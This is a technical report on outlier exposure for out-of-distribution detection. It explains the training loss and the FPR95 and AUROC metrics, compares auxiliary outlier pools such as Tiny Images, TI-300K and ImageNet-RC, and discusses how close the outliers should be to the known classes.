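# Choosing, mining and diversifying auxiliary outlier datasets for outlier exposure

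## What auxiliary outliers do in training and how the result is measured

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to give low confidence on inputs that belong to none of its classes. The training data includes a second collection of unrelated examples alongside the ordinary labelled ones, and the loss function penalises confident predictions on the unrelated examples. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and tested it on images and text. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that neighbouring fields have arrived at much the same idea under other names, including "background modeling" and semi-supervised anomaly detection. Choosing a good second collection is harder than specifying the method, which takes one line of mathematics.

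### Why a classifier can be confident on unfamiliar inputs

A neural classifier with K classes outputs K numbers, called logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all K exponentials, which gives K positive probabilities that add up to one. There is no probability for "none of these", so a network that sorts pictures into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, divides all its probability among those ten even when the picture shows a house number.

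The probability is often split very unevenly across the classes, though it could be even. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. When they gave it an image of a house number from another dataset, SVHN, its top probability was 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image.

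Networks can be confident on unfamiliar inputs partly because ordinary training computes the loss only on known-class data, so nothing discourages high confidence elsewhere. The network's geometry makes this worse, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows. Networks with the common ReLU activation compute piecewise linear functions. They divide the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually stays within one region. From there, the gap between the largest logit and the rest typically grows in proportion to distance, and softmax turns this growing gap into a probability approaching one. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that an input is familiar, though this argument doesn't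 fully explain the house number, because it assumes unlimited distance and pixel values have a fixed range.

A model's confidence still tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, therefore proposed the largest softmax probability as a score, while warning that this probability is misleading in isolation. An operator sets a threshold, and the system classifies inputs that score above it and abstains on those that score below. The operator can choose the threshold using only known-class data, for instance so that 95% of held-out known inputs pass. OE keeps this procedure and tries to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

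### Three sources of data

The known-class data, also called in-distribution data, is labeled and defines the K classes. The auxiliary outliers are unfamiliar examples used in training, and they need no labels. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs arrive after deployment, so nobody can collect them in advance. This report follows *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) in using "outliers" only for training examples and "OOD data" only for test inputs.

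OE is a bet that what the classifier picks up from the second source carries over to the third. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put a bound on that bet. Under certain assumptions, and with high probability, the expected loss on known data and real OOD data together is no greater than the sum of these terms:

- the lowest expected loss any setting of the model could reach on known data and auxiliary outliers
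- a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the auxiliary outliers and the real OOD inputs (the least average distance one must move the examples of one distribution to turn it into the other)
- two sampling terms, which shrink as the numbers of known examples and outliers grow.

Drawing more outliers from the same pool shrinks only the sampling term. The distance term does not change, which is the formal reason that the choice of collection matters. But this is an upper bound, so a large distance weakens the guarantee without proving that detection will fail. For example, when Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a house-number classifier to natural photographs, its AUROC (a measure defined below) for detecting emojis and icons rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

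### The training objective

For a classifier that uses the largest softmax probability as its score, the quantity to minimise is

loss = average over known examples of −log f_y(x) + λ × average over outliers of H(U; f(x′))

In the first term, x is a known example, y is its correct class, and f_y(x) is the probability the network gives that class. This term is the standard cross-entropy loss, which falls as that probability rises. In the second term, x′ is an auxiliary outlier and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. H is the cross-entropy from the network's output to U, which equals −(1/K) times the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the network gives the K classes. The weight λ scales the second term.

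Suppose a network with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The sum of the logarithms is ln 0.91 + 9 × ln 0.01, or about −41.5, so the cross-entropy against the uniform distribution is about 4.15. Almost all of this comes from the nine small probabilities, because the logarithm is large and negative near zero. The lowest possible value is ln 10, about 2.30, which is reached only when all ten probabilities are 0.10. The gradient for each logit is its class's current probability minus 0.10, so a training step lowers the top logit in proportion to 0.81 and raises each of the others in proportion to 0.09. Once the top probability, which is the outlier's score, has fallen to 0.19 and the other nine have risen to 0.09, the cross-entropy is 2.33 and the gradients are only 0.09 and −0.01.

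Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values on validation sets of noise and deliberately corrupted known-class data, so they did not tune on the test OOD data. For most image experiments, they fine-tuned a trained classifier with the combined loss for ten passes over the known data. On CIFAR-10, this raised the classification error negligibly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with the outliers gave a lower error, 4.26%, but it takes longer and sometimes needs more memory.

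The uniform target has since drawn criticism. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but a target of equal probabilities trains the network to ignore this. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, call this "over-softening" and replace the uniform target with a smoothed version of the network's own prediction. On CIFAR-10, their detector wrongly accepted a smaller share of OOD inputs than plain OE, by about 2.5 percentage points.

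Two other targets recur in research on outlier selection. The first adds an outlier class, a (K+1)th output meaning "none of these", and labels every training outlier with it. The detector then rejects any input whose probability for that class reaches a threshold. The second uses an energy margin. An input's energy is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits, and the loss penalises known examples with energy above one limit and outliers with energy below a second, higher limit.

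The outlier class looks more competitive with the uniform target now than it did in 2018, when Hendrycks and colleagues found it the weaker of the two. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, OCL, a method that uses an outlier class, came within a point of OE's AUROC on OOD inputs that resemble the CIFAR classes. However, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease images, notes that adding a class to an already fine-tuned network disrupts its features, so its outlier-class experiment restarted from general ImageNet weights. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with the energy margin and with OE on the same data and settings. The share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted was 3.32% with the energy margin and 8.53% with OE on CIFAR-10, and 47.55% and 58.10% on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the dataset.

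### FPR95 and AUROC

The two most common measures in the literature are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as known at the threshold where it accepts 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more outlying score than a random known input. It is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for random guessing.

Suppose twenty known images have top probabilities of 0.99 (ten images), 0.80 (nine) and 0.55 (one), and five OOD images have 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.80 accepts nineteen of the twenty known images, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD image at 0.90, so FPR95 is one in five, or 20%. Matching every OOD image with every known image makes 100 pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in which the OOD image has the lower top probability. This is true of 10 pairs for the 0.90 image, 19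 for the 0.70 image and 20 for each of the other three. The total is 89, so AUROC is 89%.

FPR95 and AUROC can disagree because FPR95 describes a single strict threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an example with 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as outliers. Its method, RecOE, improved FPR95 from OE's 69.17% to 63.57%, but AUROC dropped from 85.78% to 80.78%. An operator who will run near the 95% threshold might prefer RecOE, but someone who doesn't yet know the operating point has less reason to.

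FPR95 values from different years may not be comparable because the convention has changed. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues treated OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of *known* inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of *OOD* inputs. In the example above, catching at least 95% of the five OOD images requires catching all five, including the one at 0.90. The detector must then reject everything at 0.90 or below, which includes ten of the twenty known images. The same detector on the same data therefore scores 50% under the 2018 convention and 20% under the later one.

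Papers from 2020 onward, including those by Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, use the later definition. Wan and colleagues credit their metrics to the 2018 paper but define FPR95 the other way round. The 2018 figures for OE, 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and 38.5% on CIFAR-100, therefore aren't comparable with the 8.53% and 58.10% that Liu and colleagues obtained when they reran OE, which they also did on different test sets. AUROC avoids the problem of definition because swapping the positive and negative classes leaves it unchanged. Even when papers use the same definition and the same six test sets, results depend on the network and the training recipe. Chen and colleagues report an FPR95 of 3.66% for OE on CIFAR-10, compared with the 8.53% from Liu and colleagues.

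### What the first experiments found

In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues compared the softmax score before and after fine-tuning with OE. The outliers came from large scraped or labelled image collections. Each AUROC below is an average over eight or nine test sets and ten runs.

| Known classes | AUROC before OE (%) | AUROC after OE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
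| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 object classes) | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The average gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit because three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 consist of synthetic noise or blobs, where the gains were huge. On Gaussian noise, for example, AUROC rose from 64.7% to 95.7%. Over the five sets of real photographs, the average still rose substantially, from 73.1% to about 83.5%. AUROC barely changed on CIFAR-10, the test set most like the known classes, rising from 75.4% to 75.7%. The scene classifier also improved little on unfamiliar scenes, with AUROC rising from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 categories outside its own 365.

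More recent tests separate near-OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly don't. Wan and colleagues reran OE in 2026 under OpenOOD v1.5, a shared benchmark that makes this split. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, OE raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% and far-OOD AUROC from 90.7% to 96.0%. On CIFAR-100, it raised near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3%, which seems to fix the 2018 weakness. Part of that gain may come from the setup, since the outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both come from Tiny ImageNet, though from different categories.

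With larger images, the benefit nearly disappears. When 200 ImageNet-1K classes were in-distribution and the other 800 served as outliers, near-OOD AUROC rose only from 83.3% to 84.5%, and far-OOD AUROC fell from 90.1% to 88.2%. The 2018 gains are therefore real for small images but may not extend to a modern classifier at full resolution.

### What a practitioner has to decide

The first decision is where to get the outliers, and sometimes there is little choice. A team working with English text can draw on C4, a very large collection of web pages. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes harder cases, such as translating from a less widely spoken language, or detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound, where there are many recordings of healthy machines but few of varied defects.

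After choosing a source, the team must decide how closely the outliers should resemble the known classes, how many to use and how many kinds to include. A large scraped pool may also contain pictures of the known classes, so the team must decide how thoroughly to clean it. Using these pictures as outliers works against the first term of the loss, because the model is trained to predict "cat" confidently on one photograph and to give a uniform prediction on another just like it. The team can then sample the pool at random, pick the examples that are hardest for its current model, or select for variety. It can also make new outliers by mixing and distorting the ones it has.

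A detector that has trained on a test source can score well by recognising the quirks of that dataset. The time-series benchmark in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore takes its auxiliary outliers from one group of OOD sources and its test inputs from a separate group. The paper states that the original form of OE permits some overlap between auxiliary outliers and test OOD data, but the 2018 paper that introduced OE defines the two as disjoint.

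## Choosing a source collection

Teams usually download a large public collection assembled for another purpose and treat everything in it as an outlier, rather than collecting outliers by hand. A suitable collection covers many kinds of content, looks like real data and has about the same resolution as the known-class images. The team also needs permission to use it.

Breadth matters because nobody knows what inputs a deployed classifier will receive. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting outliers when the pool was CIFAR-10, which contains only ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For text, they used sentences from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, as the pool for three different classifiers. AUROC rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for newsgroup topics, from 82.1% to 99.3% for question types, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for the sentiment of film reviews.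 For the film reviews, a pool of Project Gutenberg books gave an AUROC of 90.1%, so one broad pool could replace another.

Resolution matters because a network learns whichever features most easily lower its loss. If the known images are sharp photographs and the outliers are enlarged thumbnails, the network can satisfy both terms of the loss by recognising blur, and it may still be confident on a sharp photograph of something unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues judged 32×32 images too coarse for their Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, so they used a different outlier pool for those two.

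### Real images against noise and generated images

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether noise or generated images could replace a real outlier collection, since noise is free and a generator can produce unlimited images. When they used images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new OOD inputs no better than before.

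Generated images did slightly better. Hendrycks and colleagues used a method by Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) that trains a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN learns to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learns to give them low confidence. Hendrycks's team then fine-tuned the same network with OE on real photographs. The FPR95 values below follow the 2018 convention, so they are comparable only with each other.

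| Known classes | Measure | No outliers (%) | GAN images (%) | GAN images, then photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |

The photographs were used in addition to the GAN images, so the last column doesn't show how this network would have done with photographs alone. The comparison also put the GAN method at somewhat of a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues tuned a separate network for each source of OOD inputs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with default settings for all of them. Using one network is the fairer test of a detector that must handle unknown inputs, but the GAN method wasn't designed for that setting.

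The result also dates from 2018, when GANs couldn't stably generate Tiny ImageNet or Places365 images, so the team didn't test them there. Diffusion models have since produced photorealistic outliers, for example in DREAM-OOD (2023), and the 2018 figures are weak evidence of how well those work. Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, suggest considering synthetic outliers when the available pool is small or very different from the known data. For ordinary photographs, where large real collections exist, downloading one is still the obvious place to start.

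### The rise and withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

For several years the usual choice was 80 Million Tiny Images, which Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman described in a 2008 paper of the same name. They ran about 75,000 nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, through internet image search engines and stored the resulting 79,302,017 images at 32×32 pixels. Nobody checked the images by hand, so the noun attached to a picture may not match what it shows. This would be a serious flaw in a dataset for training classifiers, but it hardly matters for OE, which ignores the labels.

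The collection suited early OE research unusually well. Its images were already the size of CIFAR and SVHN images, and its nouns covered far more than ten or a hundred classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of it, so the known images and the outliers had been shrunk in the same way, and a network couldn't use traces of the shrinking to tell them apart. This overlap also means that the pool contains known-class images, which a team has to remove. After the 2018 OE paper used the collection, later researchers had a further reason to adopt it, because their results would be easier to compare. By 2020, Chen and colleagues called it a common setting.

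The creators withdrew the collection in June 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported in *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* that its categories included racist and misogynistic slurs. The creators had automatically copied nouns from WordNet, including the slurs, and search engines had returned offensive pictures for those words. The creators decided against publishing a corrected version because there were too many images to inspect and people often can't recognise what a 32×32-pixel picture shows. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

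TI-300K, a subset of 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, is still in use. Its compilers removed pictures of the CIFAR classes, pictures of the scene types in two common test sets (Places and LSUN) and pictures with offensive metadata. It is debatable whether this cleaning is enough, because the creators of the full dataset asked people to delete every copy, and a metadata filter can't catch an offensive picture filed under a harmless noun. Using the subset does keep new CIFAR results comparable with old ones. Researchers also still use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which come from the same parent dataset, although people checked those images by hand. TI-300K therefore seems defensible for reproducing an earlier result. It is harder to justify in a new system, where a company would be building on data it has been asked to delete.

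### Pools derived from ImageNet

Most replacement datasets for photographs come from ImageNet, which also takes its categories from WordNet but has human-checked labels. The table compares these replacements with the two older pools.

| Pool | Size | Resolution | Suitable known data | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 79.3 million images | 32×32 | CIFAR, SVHN | Withdrawn; contains CIFAR classes |
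| TI-300K | 300,000 images | 32×32 | CIFAR, mainly to reproduce older results | Comes from the withdrawn collection |
| ImageNet-RC | 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes | 64×64, cropped to 32×32 | CIFAR, SVHN | Some classes overlap with CIFAR; crops may show only part of an object |
| TIN-597 | 597 ImageNet classes | Low; used at 32×32 | CIFAR | Shares its source with a common near-OOD test set |
| ImageNet-22K | About 14 million images in about 22,000 classes | Full-size photographs | Tiny ImageNet, Places365 | Very large; includes the ImageNet-1K classes |
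| ImageNet-21K-P | About 11 million images in over 10,000 classes | Full-size photographs, usually resized to 224×224 | ImageNet-1K | Known classes need removing; rare categories are missing |
| Held-out ImageNet-1K classes | About 1 million images in 800 classes | Full-size photographs, usually resized to 224×224 | 100 or 200 other ImageNet classes | Narrower; useless if all 1,000 classes are known |

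ImageNet-RC has the most published comparisons for small images. Chen and colleagues make it by taking a random 32×32 crop of each picture in a 64×64 version of ImageNet. They acknowledge that some ImageNet classes overlap with the CIFAR classes, but argue that a random crop will very probably miss the object. They don't test this, and it seems optimistic. ImageNet photographs often have one large object near the middle, so a crop covering a quarter of the picture may well include part of it.

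Hendrycks and colleagues used ImageNet-22K as the outlier pool for their larger images, after removing everything in ImageNet-1K to keep the pool separate from their test data. That pool is now hard to reproduce exactly because ImageNet's maintainers have since removed most of the categories that describe people, for reasons much like those that led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. For ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned-up version, Tal Ridnik and colleagues (2021) dropped the categories with few images and resized the remaining images. A researcher can also create a held-out pool by treating some ImageNet classes as known and others as outliers. All the outliers then come from the same source as the known data, which leaves the network fewer shortcuts for telling them apart.

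ImageNet's terms of access allow only non-commercial research and teaching, so a company that wants to ship a detector may need another dataset, even if ImageNet would suit its images well.

### What happens when only the pool changes

In the most direct comparison of two pools, Chen and colleagues trained several detectors with Tiny Images and again with ImageNet-RC, then averaged the results over six sets of OOD images. The table gives FPR95 under the modern convention for plain OE and for their own method, ATOM. ATOM selects outliers that are hard for its detector to identify and also trains on adversarially altered versions of them.

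| Known classes | Method | FPR95 with Tiny Images (%) | FPR95 with ImageNet-RC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | OE | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | ATOM | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 3.66 | 9.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69 | 4.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 49.21 | 18.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30 | 15.49 |

The new pool cut ATOM's errors by half and OE's by more than half on CIFAR-100, but more than doubled both on CIFAR-10. The OE results are clearer evidence of the pool's effect, because ATOM's setting for how hard its outliers should be also changed. Each figure comes from a single training run, but all five methods with results on both pools improved on CIFAR-100, and four of them got worse on CIFAR-10.

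Ming and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with five runs per figure and got nearly the same result for plain OE, an FPR95 of 4.33% with Tiny Images and 9.66% with ImageNet-RC. Their own method, POEM, which looks for outliers near an estimated boundary, scored 1.56% and 2.54%. The gap between the two datasets is less certain for POEM than for OE, because POEM's result with ImageNet-RC varied by about half a point between runs.

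The effect on CIFAR-10 also looks much smaller in AUROC. For plain OE, Chen and colleagues report 98.82% with Tiny Images and 98.35% with ImageNet-RC. Nearly all OOD images were easy to detect with either pool, and the two detectors differed mainly on a small group of difficult images near the threshold. On CIFAR-100 the gap is large on both measures, with AUROC rising from 88.05% to 95.27%.

The choice of pool can affect results more than the choice of method. On CIFAR-100 with Tiny Images as the pool, moving from plain OE to ATOM lowered FPR95 by about 17 points. Keeping plain OE but switching the pool to ImageNet-RC lowered it by about 31 points. With ImageNet-RC, ATOM was only 3 points better than OE and took about 21 hours to train, compared with 5 for OE. It therefore makes sense to try a second pool before trying a more sophisticated way of selecting from the first. Comparing results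 from papers that used different pools is also a poor way to judge which method is better.

### Why no pool wins everywhere

The known classes are probably part of the answer. A pool that is clearly unfamiliar to a classifier with ten classes may be less so to one with a hundred, since more of its pictures will show one of the known classes. This could explain why Tiny Images did badly on CIFAR-100, but Chen and colleagues think such pictures make up a small share of the pool after cleaning, and neither team ran an experiment to isolate the effect. The cropping in ImageNet-RC may also matter. CIFAR images mostly show a whole object, so crops of object parts differ from them in framing as well as content, which may help with some known classes and hurt with others.

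The test data matters just as much. Both teams averaged over the same six test sets, of which four contain scenes (Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN), one contains textures and one contains house numbers. The average therefore largely reflects how well a pool teaches a network to reject scenes, and a team that expects unfamiliar animals can learn little from it.

Even among scene datasets, the errors are concentrated. When Ming and colleagues trained POEM with ImageNet-RC on CIFAR-100, it wrongly accepted none of the images in iSUN or in LSUN-resize, which contains shrunken photographs. It accepted 49.85% of the images in LSUN-crop, which contains small patches cut from photographs, and this accounts for over two thirds of its average error. The same model accepted only 5.92% of Places365. This is odd because Places365 is usually among the harder sets. For CIFAR-10 with Tiny Images,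 for instance, Chen and colleagues report that OE accepted 11.08% of Places365 and 0.97% of LSUN-crop. Either the pool, the method or both changed which scenes are hard, or the labels of the LSUN-crop and Places365 columns are swapped in the POEM results.

The zeros are also suspicious, because the network may have learned to reject the faint traces that shrinking leaves in an image's pixels. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that, for CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as the pool, OE again accepts 0.00% of iSUN and LSUN-resize, but 44.86% of Places365. Both pools consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and iSUN and LSUN-resize consist of shrunken scenes.

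The better pool can also depend on whether the detector faces adversarial attacks. Chen and colleagues tested OOD images that they had corrupted, for example with blur or noise, and then altered adversarially to pass as known. ATOM on CIFAR-10 accepted 38.89% of these images with Tiny Images and 18.35% with ImageNet-RC. For this classifier and method, ImageNet-RC is therefore the better pool for attacks, although Tiny Images is better for ordinary inputs.

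### Full-size photographs

Early results for OE on larger images were mixed. In 2018, OE with ImageNet-22K as the pool greatly improved classifiers of Tiny ImageNet objects and Places365 scenes. But in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on 224×224 ImageNet photographs with detectors that each learned a single class and had to reject all others. AUROC averaged 56.1%, barely better than guessing. These detectors had no set of known classes to tell apart, so the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary classifiers, but it is consistent with Wan and colleagues' later finding that OE hardly helped a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes.

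*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as the known classes and ImageNet-21K-P as the outlier pool. The test images come from iNaturalist (photographs of species), SUN and Places (scenes) and a set of textures. The OE methods fine-tune a ResNet-50, a standard network for such images, for four passes over the data.

| Method | Trains on outliers | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
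|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | No | 75.23 | 76.67 |
| OE | Yes | 61.94 | 81.58 |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 49.54 | 88.14 |
| RecOE | Yes | 36.32 | 91.06 |

Plain OE improves on the softmax score, but part of that gain may not come from the outliers. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the known classes from 68.72% to 75.90%, so the original network was a rather weak starting point, and further training on known data alone might have improved detection. Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, beats plain OE without using any outliers. At this scale, a pool of millions of images helps little unless the method makes better use of it.

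RecOE, the paper's own method, tries to do so by working on features, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before its logits. It learns two subspaces, one for known images and one for outliers, each with 512 of the 2,048 dimensions of the feature space. If z is a feature vector, after normalisation and centring, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, the reconstruction error is

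e(z; U) = ‖z − UUᵀz‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared length of what remains of z after projection onto a subspace. Training lowers the error of known images in the known subspace and of outliers in the outlier subspace. It also penalises images that the opposite subspace reconstructs too well, and discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. At test time, the score is the error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the known subspace. An image with errors of 0.6 and 0.1 respectively scores 0.5 and looks familiar, while one with the errors reversed scores −0.5 and looks unfamiliar.

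The pool's structure seems to contribute only modestly. A version of RecOE with only the known subspace reached an FPR95 of 38.18%, less than two points worse than the full method. A version with only the outlier subspace scored 76.61%, worse than the plain softmax score. Results differ widely between test sets. RecOE accepted 7.85% of the iNaturalist images but 55.08% of the textures, while Mahalanobis++ accepted only 5.71% of the textures. ImageNet has many categories of plants and animals but few of bare texture, so the pool's coverage is a likely reason for RecOE's uneven results.

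With the narrower pool of 800 ImageNet classes mentioned earlier, RecOE kept its lead over plain OE in FPR95 but lost the AUROC lead of more than 9 points that it had with ImageNet-21K-P. The paper takes this as a sign that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a diverse pool. Only the FPR95 figures support that reading. The number of known classes also changed, so it isn't clear whether that or the narrower pool eliminated the AUROC lead. A team that has only a few hundred outlier classes should rerun the comparison with plain OE before relying on the lead RecOE showed with the larger pool.

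## Choosing how close the outliers are to the known classes

The closeness of an outlier collection can mean its distance to the known classes or its distance to the OOD inputs the classifier will receive in use. For a classifier of house numbers, photographs of letters are close to the known classes and photographs of mountains are far from them. The letters are also close to the expected OOD inputs if people will mostly send pictures of shop signs, but the mountains are closer if people will mostly send holiday pictures.

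The bound from Wang and colleagues depends directly on the outliers' distance to the real OOD inputs. It also depends indirectly on the outliers' distance to the known classes, because it includes the lowest loss that any setting of the model could reach. That loss rises when some outliers are so close to the known classes that no model can tell them from known examples.

Each distance also has two parts, appearance and content. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines near-OOD images as those that look like the known data but show something else, and far-OOD images as those that differ in both respects. An image can also look different but show the same thing, such as a sketch of a cat given to a classifier of cat photographs. A team that measures only appearance might choose such sketches as outliers, which would train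 the classifier to be less confident on images of cats.

### Estimating the distances

**Label hierarchies.** If both collections have category names, a team can look up a pair of names in WordNet and find their lowest shared ancestor. A common similarity measure divides twice that ancestor's depth by the sum of the two categories' depths. Categories at depths 10 and 8 with their lowest shared ancestor at depth 6 score 12/18, or 0.67. The measure ignores appearance. In WordNet, a killer whale is closer to a hamster than to a great white shark because whales and hamsters are both mammals, but a classifier is more likely to confuse the whale with the shark. The measure also needs reliable labels, which scraped pools often lack.

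**Distances between features.** A team can run an outlier through the classifier and measure how far its features lie from those of the nearest known images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* does this for a classifier of apple-leaf diseases, using the cosine distance to the five nearest training images. This distance separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the softmax score. (The paper's results table gives 0.415 for what appears to be the same softmax score, so the size of the gap is uncertain.) After fine-tuning with the energy margin, the AUROC of the feature distance rose to 0.98 for the same flowers. Because the distance depends on the network as well as the images, a team should recompute it after training.

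Mukhoti and colleagues compare whole collections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of features from a standard image network. FID mostly tracks appearance. When they restyled CIFAR-10 images but kept the classes recognisable, the FID to the originals was very high.

**Disagreement between classifiers.** For content, Mukhoti and colleagues train several networks on the known classes and measure how much their predictions for an image differ. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "truck" a probability of 1, each prediction has zero entropy but their average has an entropy of ln 2, so the score is about 0.69. If both networks give each class a probability of one half, as they might for an ambiguous image, the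 score is zero because their predictions are the same. The score fails when the networks make the same mistake. If they all classify a school bus as a truck with high probability, the bus gets a low score, as an image from a known class would.

**Image-text models.** CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. A team can compare each outlier with captions that name the known classes and use the highest similarity as its closeness. The outliers need no labels, but the model has to work well on the subject. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak on some specialised tasks, such as detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. Writing in a picture can also cause errors. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues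 put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

A team can also use any of these estimates for the distance to the expected inputs, but only if it has examples of those inputs or reasonable stand-ins. Stand-ins could be inputs that staff rejected in an earlier system, or categories that users are likely to confuse with the known ones.

Human judgement isn't a safe substitute. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* chose cars as an easy test for its leaf classifier and flowers as a hard one. Before any training on outliers, the softmax score had an AUROC of 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers, both worse than guessing. Its AUROC on textures was 77.5%.

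### When distant outliers are enough

The 2018 experiments gave a strong reason not to worry much about closeness. Hendrycks and colleagues used photographs from Tiny Images as outliers to train a house-number classifier to detect emojis and letters. When the detector had to catch 95% of emojis and icons, the share of house numbers wrongly flagged fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. When it had to catch 95% of letters from street photographs, the share fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. Detection improved even though both the emojis and the letters were far from the outliers, and the letters were close to the known digits.

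Preliminary experiments with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gave a similar result. With Tiny Images as the pool, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 94.2% to 97.0%. This measure gives more weight to rare OOD inputs than AUROC does. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that real and varied data is enough, whereas earlier work had assumed that outliers must be synthetic or carefully selected to lie close to the known data.

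Digits are a favourable case, though, because the ten classes look alike and occupy a small part of the space of possible images. A network that learns to make low-confidence predictions on every image without a digit will nearly always be right to do so. The classifier was also good at detecting OOD inputs before OE. Distant outliers may help less when the known classes are varied or the OOD inputs differ from them only in detail.

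### Easy cues and the case for close outliers

Distant outliers make it easier for a network to use a shortcut, such as recognising blur, instead of learning where the known classes end. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected this problem in their text experiments, where detection improved significantly when they preprocessed the outlier text to be closer to the known text.

For example, their character-level language model used Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, as the known data and Wikipedia text as the outliers. The team converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and deleted every character that didn't occur in Penn Treebank. Otherwise, one capital letter or unusual symbol could have identified a passage as an outlier, whatever it was about.

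The problem persists in recent work on images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets, meaning differences in appearance such as sharpness or lighting. It describes the SCOOD benchmark, which counters this by mixing known-class images into the unlabelled pool, so the network can't separate known from unfamiliar images just by recognising which dataset they came from.

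This evidence mainly supports matching the outliers' appearance to the known data. Lowercasing an article about volcanoes doesn't make its content more like financial news. A team can therefore resize, crop and compress its outliers the same way as its known images, even if it wants their content to be very different.

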